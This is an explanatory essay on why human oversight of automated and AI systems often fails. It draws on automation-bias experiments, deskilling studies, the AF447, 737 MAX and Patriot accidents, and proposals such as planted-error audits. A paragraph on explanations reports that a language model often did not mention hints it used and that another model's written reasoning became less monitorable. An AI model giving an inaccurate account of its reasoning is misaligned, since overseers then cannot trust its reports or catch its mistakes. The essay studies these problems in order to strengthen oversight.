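Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people have difficulty catching the mistakes of automated systems in industrial plants and cockpits. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so operators keep the rest, including taking over when something unexpected goes wrong. These cases are the rarest and hardest, and automation takes away the everyday practice that used to prepare operators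 for them.

A practised operator can move a plant to a new setting with few adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct. The unpractised operator then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy control. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but there is no time for that in an emergency. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on staff who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

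Watching a machine is hard too. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more information into account, the person can't check each decision as it happens, a job Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

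In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for a particular kind of object missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If people reviewed an AI's work in the same way, they would be more likely to miss each mistake as the AI improved, but they would miss fewer mistakes in total. With an AI that was wrong half the time, 3.5% of all cases would stay wrong (0.50 × 0.07), and with one that was wrong once in 100 cases, only 0.3% would (0.01 × 0.30). The more reliable AI would be worse overall only if its remaining mistakes were much more severe.

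### Looking straight at the problem

In experiments at Volvo, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a track for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved aside and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the drivers had to steer or brake themselves. Twenty-one of them (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Neither reminders during the drive nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented this.

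All the drivers who crashed had reported high trust in the automation, and some never put their hands on the wheel. They saw the object but didn't understand that they had to act. The test had only 76 drivers, so the true share who would crash could be from about 19% to 39%. People on a test track may also assume that nobody will let them get hurt. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that people supervising the automation started to avoid hazards later than people who were driving themselves, and had less time left before a collision.

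Experts are also prone to automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, they chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time, and the most experienced 46%.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The two Wharton business school researchers gave 1,372 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

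In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who had it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time, but many of them would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of the chatbot's influence, because the researchers randomly assigned who had it.

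Relying on the chatbot was not foolish on average. Having it available raised scores by 25.2 points when it was right and lowered them by 14.3 points when it was wrong. If people relied on it equally at any level of accuracy, they would gain from it as long as it was right more than

$$\frac{14.3}{14.3+25.2} \approx 36\%$$

of the time. So people can make fewer mistakes with an AI and still provide little protection against the mistakes it does make. They may not notice this themselves. People with the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

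In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback. Immediate feedback is also rare in high-stakes work. A doctor, for example, may not learn for years that they missed a tumour on a scan.

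### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

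The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Combinations beat both when people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for three tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

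A simple model shows how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's. Let $h$ and $a$ be the accuracy of the people and the AI, and suppose that their errors are independent. If people pick the right answer in a share $s$ of the cases where exactly one of the two is right, their accuracy together is

$$P = ha + \left[h(1-a) + a(1-h)\right]s$$

For the birds, $s$ is about 86%, so people were good at telling when the AI was wrong. For the hotel reviews, $s$ is only about 60%, lower than the 69% people would have reached by always accepting the AI's answer.

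Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust an AI system. If so, human review works best when AI systems are worse than people at the task, and becomes less effective as the systems improve. That would be a serious problem for plans that rely on human review of very capable AI.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People working with AI again did better than people working alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this comparison can't establish that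 dividing the work caused the improvement. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding and reading the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

These averages don't measure how much harm each mistake does. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects five of them but introduces ten new ones, raising the total to 25. If one of the five corrected errors would have killed a patient and the ten new ones only led to repeat tests, the hospital should still keep the reviewer. Most experiments include too few very severe mistakes to show whether reviewers prevent more harm than they cause.

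### Losing the skill

The Swedish breast-screening trial tested how radiologists perform with AI, but it couldn't show how they would perform if they had to go back to working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied that question at four Polish centres. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that points out possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date.

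The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). Chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which gave the centres room for patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may miss more. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before it was introduced. A loss of unaided skill doesn't easily explain that, so the workload or the mix of patients may account for part of the fall. The average number of advanced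 adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

The doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI during the later period. If the AI did cause the decline, this regular practice was not enough to prevent it, and the AI may have made the doctors less attentive rather than less skilled.

This is still an early finding. Apart from this study, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of doctors losing skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring.

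Pilots have long worked with automation. In 2014 the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft by hand had held up fairly well, even among those who seldom used it. Many had more trouble with the mental skills they would need to catch a machine's mistake, such as keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

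### Three failed takeovers

On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot needs reliable speed readings, so it switched off, leaving two co-pilots in control while the captain rested. The readings were wrong for less than a minute, and the crew could have kept the aircraft steady by holding its usual angle and engine power. Instead, one co-pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift.

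A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated it as invalid, and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, and all 228 people aboard died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. This closely matches Bainbridge's earlier description, because the automation handed over control in a situation it couldn't handle and the pilots had never practised.

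Boeing had left the software that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew of the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018 did not know it existed. They countered it more than 20 times, but it kept starting again because its single sensor was still giving false readings. The day before, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that the software was using to adjust the tail and landed safely.

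Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. According to a 2020 congressional report, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing reminded pilots how to switch off the motor. The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched it off in March 2019, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand.

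The Patriot missile crews who shot down two friendly jets in Iraq in 2003 had no reason to think that anything had failed. On March 23, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as a missile heading for its radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they shot the jet down, killing both airmen. On April 2, the system reported a ballistic missile, and Patriots shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot.

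The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory board, concluded in 2005 that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the missile system's software. It also pointed out that the coalition flew about 41,000 flights, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. If the system had mistaken an aircraft for a missile just once in 10,000 flights, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Almost a third of the alarms would have been false, even though the system was right about 99.99% of the aircraft. Operators who knew only that the system was very accurate would have trusted each alarm far too much.

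More practice at flying by hand might have saved the Air France flight. It would have helped the Lion Air pilots less, because they needed to know about the software, and it would not have helped the Patriot crews, who needed another source of information or more time. Yet the people who make the final decision often get the blame for all such failures. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls this position the "moral crumple zone" because the person in a highly automated system absorbs the blame for its failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. If an organisation replaces the operator without changing the design, the next operator may fail in the same way.

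### Explanations from machines and people

People might catch more mistakes if they knew why a system had made a decision. The reasons are hard to find in modern AI, whose decisions come from millions or billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually. A language model can write out its reasons, but they may not be the real ones. In 2025 Anthropic gave its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model questions with hints to the answer. When the model used a hint, it mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning a less dependable guide to what the model was doing.

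People's accounts of their own decisions are also unreliable. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, many explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

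It would therefore be unfair to reject AI just because it can't give a true account of its reasons. An auditor can also test a machine in ways that don't work on a person. A bank can find out whether an applicant's address affects a model's decision, although not why, by submitting the same loan application a thousand times and changing only the address. A loan officer would remember the application. Such tests require access to the system, which the British subpostmasters accused because of false shortfalls in Horizon did not have.

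People have a different advantage because their colleagues know them. A manager can ask follow-up questions, check the answers against documents, and recognise that someone is tired or defending a friend. These methods work reasonably well even if people don't describe their own thinking accurately. They work less well on a language model, which can produce a fluent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

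Explanations matter for the margin for error if they help people catch mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in their 2024 analysis. In 2026 they found that people improved more with AI that explained its answers, but that could happen even if the explanations made people more likely to accept every answer, right or wrong. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot gave a short rationale for its wrong answers, and most people who consulted it followed those answers.

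Bainbridge suggested that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a pace that they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. Few companies would accept this loss of efficiency for every decision, but it may be worthwhile for decisions that nobody can undo.

### Oversight as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. If a system identifies someone from a distance by face or other physical features, two people must separately confirm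 the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

The duty is law but doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force on July 27 and postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to a weapon like the Patriot.

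Knowing about automation bias may not help much, since the Volvo drivers crashed despite explicit instructions. In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect. He also argued that such policies make flawed systems look acceptable. He wants agencies to show that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

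Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage to test whether screeners notice them. A hospital or benefits agency could similarly plant known errors among an AI's outputs. If reviewers caught 70 of 100 planted errors, that would suggest they miss about 30% of real ones. The estimate could be too optimistic for kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

### Giving people a job they can do

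Asking people to approve fewer things may make their approval more useful. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 20 of which are irreversible, and a reviewer has 100 minutes to check them. The reviewer would have six seconds per action to check them all, but five minutes per action to check only the irreversible ones, which is enough to look at the original documents. But somebody has to decide beforehand which actions are irreversible, and an agent might also do lasting harm through many small steps that each look reversible.

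A person's approval of a decision may not mean that anyone has checked it, even when nearly every decision is important. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's description of its process. If the figures are right, doctors formally approved every rejection but could not have reviewed the cases in that time.

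An organisation can give reviewers enough time to check its machines' decisions by limiting how many the machines make. If a proper review takes five minutes, one person can do at most 96 in an eight-hour day, so the machine should produce no more than that per reviewer each day. The limit also reduces the damage from a flaw that every reviewer misses. But it gives up much of the speed that made the machine attractive, so managers will want to raise it. The Straits Times reports that Amazon now requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues, which will only work if the senior engineers have time to read the changes.

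Practice without the machine preserves the ability to take over. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally. In medicine, patients lose the machine's help while doctors practice without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. Switching it off for one patient in ten would lower that share by about 0.8 points on average, so doctors would miss adenomas in about eight more patients per 1,000. Training on a simulator avoids this harm, but as Bainbridge points out, nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. For extreme situations, she recommends teaching general strategies instead of specific responses.

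In an essay for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, management professor Michael Santoro argues that most human control should move to an earlier stage. He says last-second override is least reliable in combat, where people have little time and no more information than the machine. His example is a report that links a threat to a white van. Soldiers who see a white van may kill civilians if they fire or fail to stop an attack if they don't, and reducing one risk increases the other. Santoro thinks commanders should decide in advance how to balance the two risks and build that balance into the system. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as an unusual pattern of targets, instead of approving each shot.

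A British inquiry into the Patriot shootings found that the system's criteria for classifying an aircraft as a missile were too broad. A crew with one minute to act could hardly have corrected that. Even so, the Defense Science Board recommended involving operators more. Watching for patterns of error also can't protect the first victims. If a fault raises the share of wrong targets from 2% to 10%, an operator would expect five wrong targets in the first 50 instead of one, so several people may die before the pattern becomes clear.

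Santoro also rejects the objection that combat is too unpredictable for a machine, because he sees no reason to expect a stressed person to do better in a situation so new that a well-trained model fails. His argument is persuasive when the person and the machine have the same information, but weaker when the person knows something the designers left out, as Petrov did when he judged that a real American attack would involve more than five missiles. A system designed to allow for such cases would give operators a separate source of information and enough time to use it.

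When a process can fail within seconds, people don't have time to intervene. Bainbridge thought such a process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concluded that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process.
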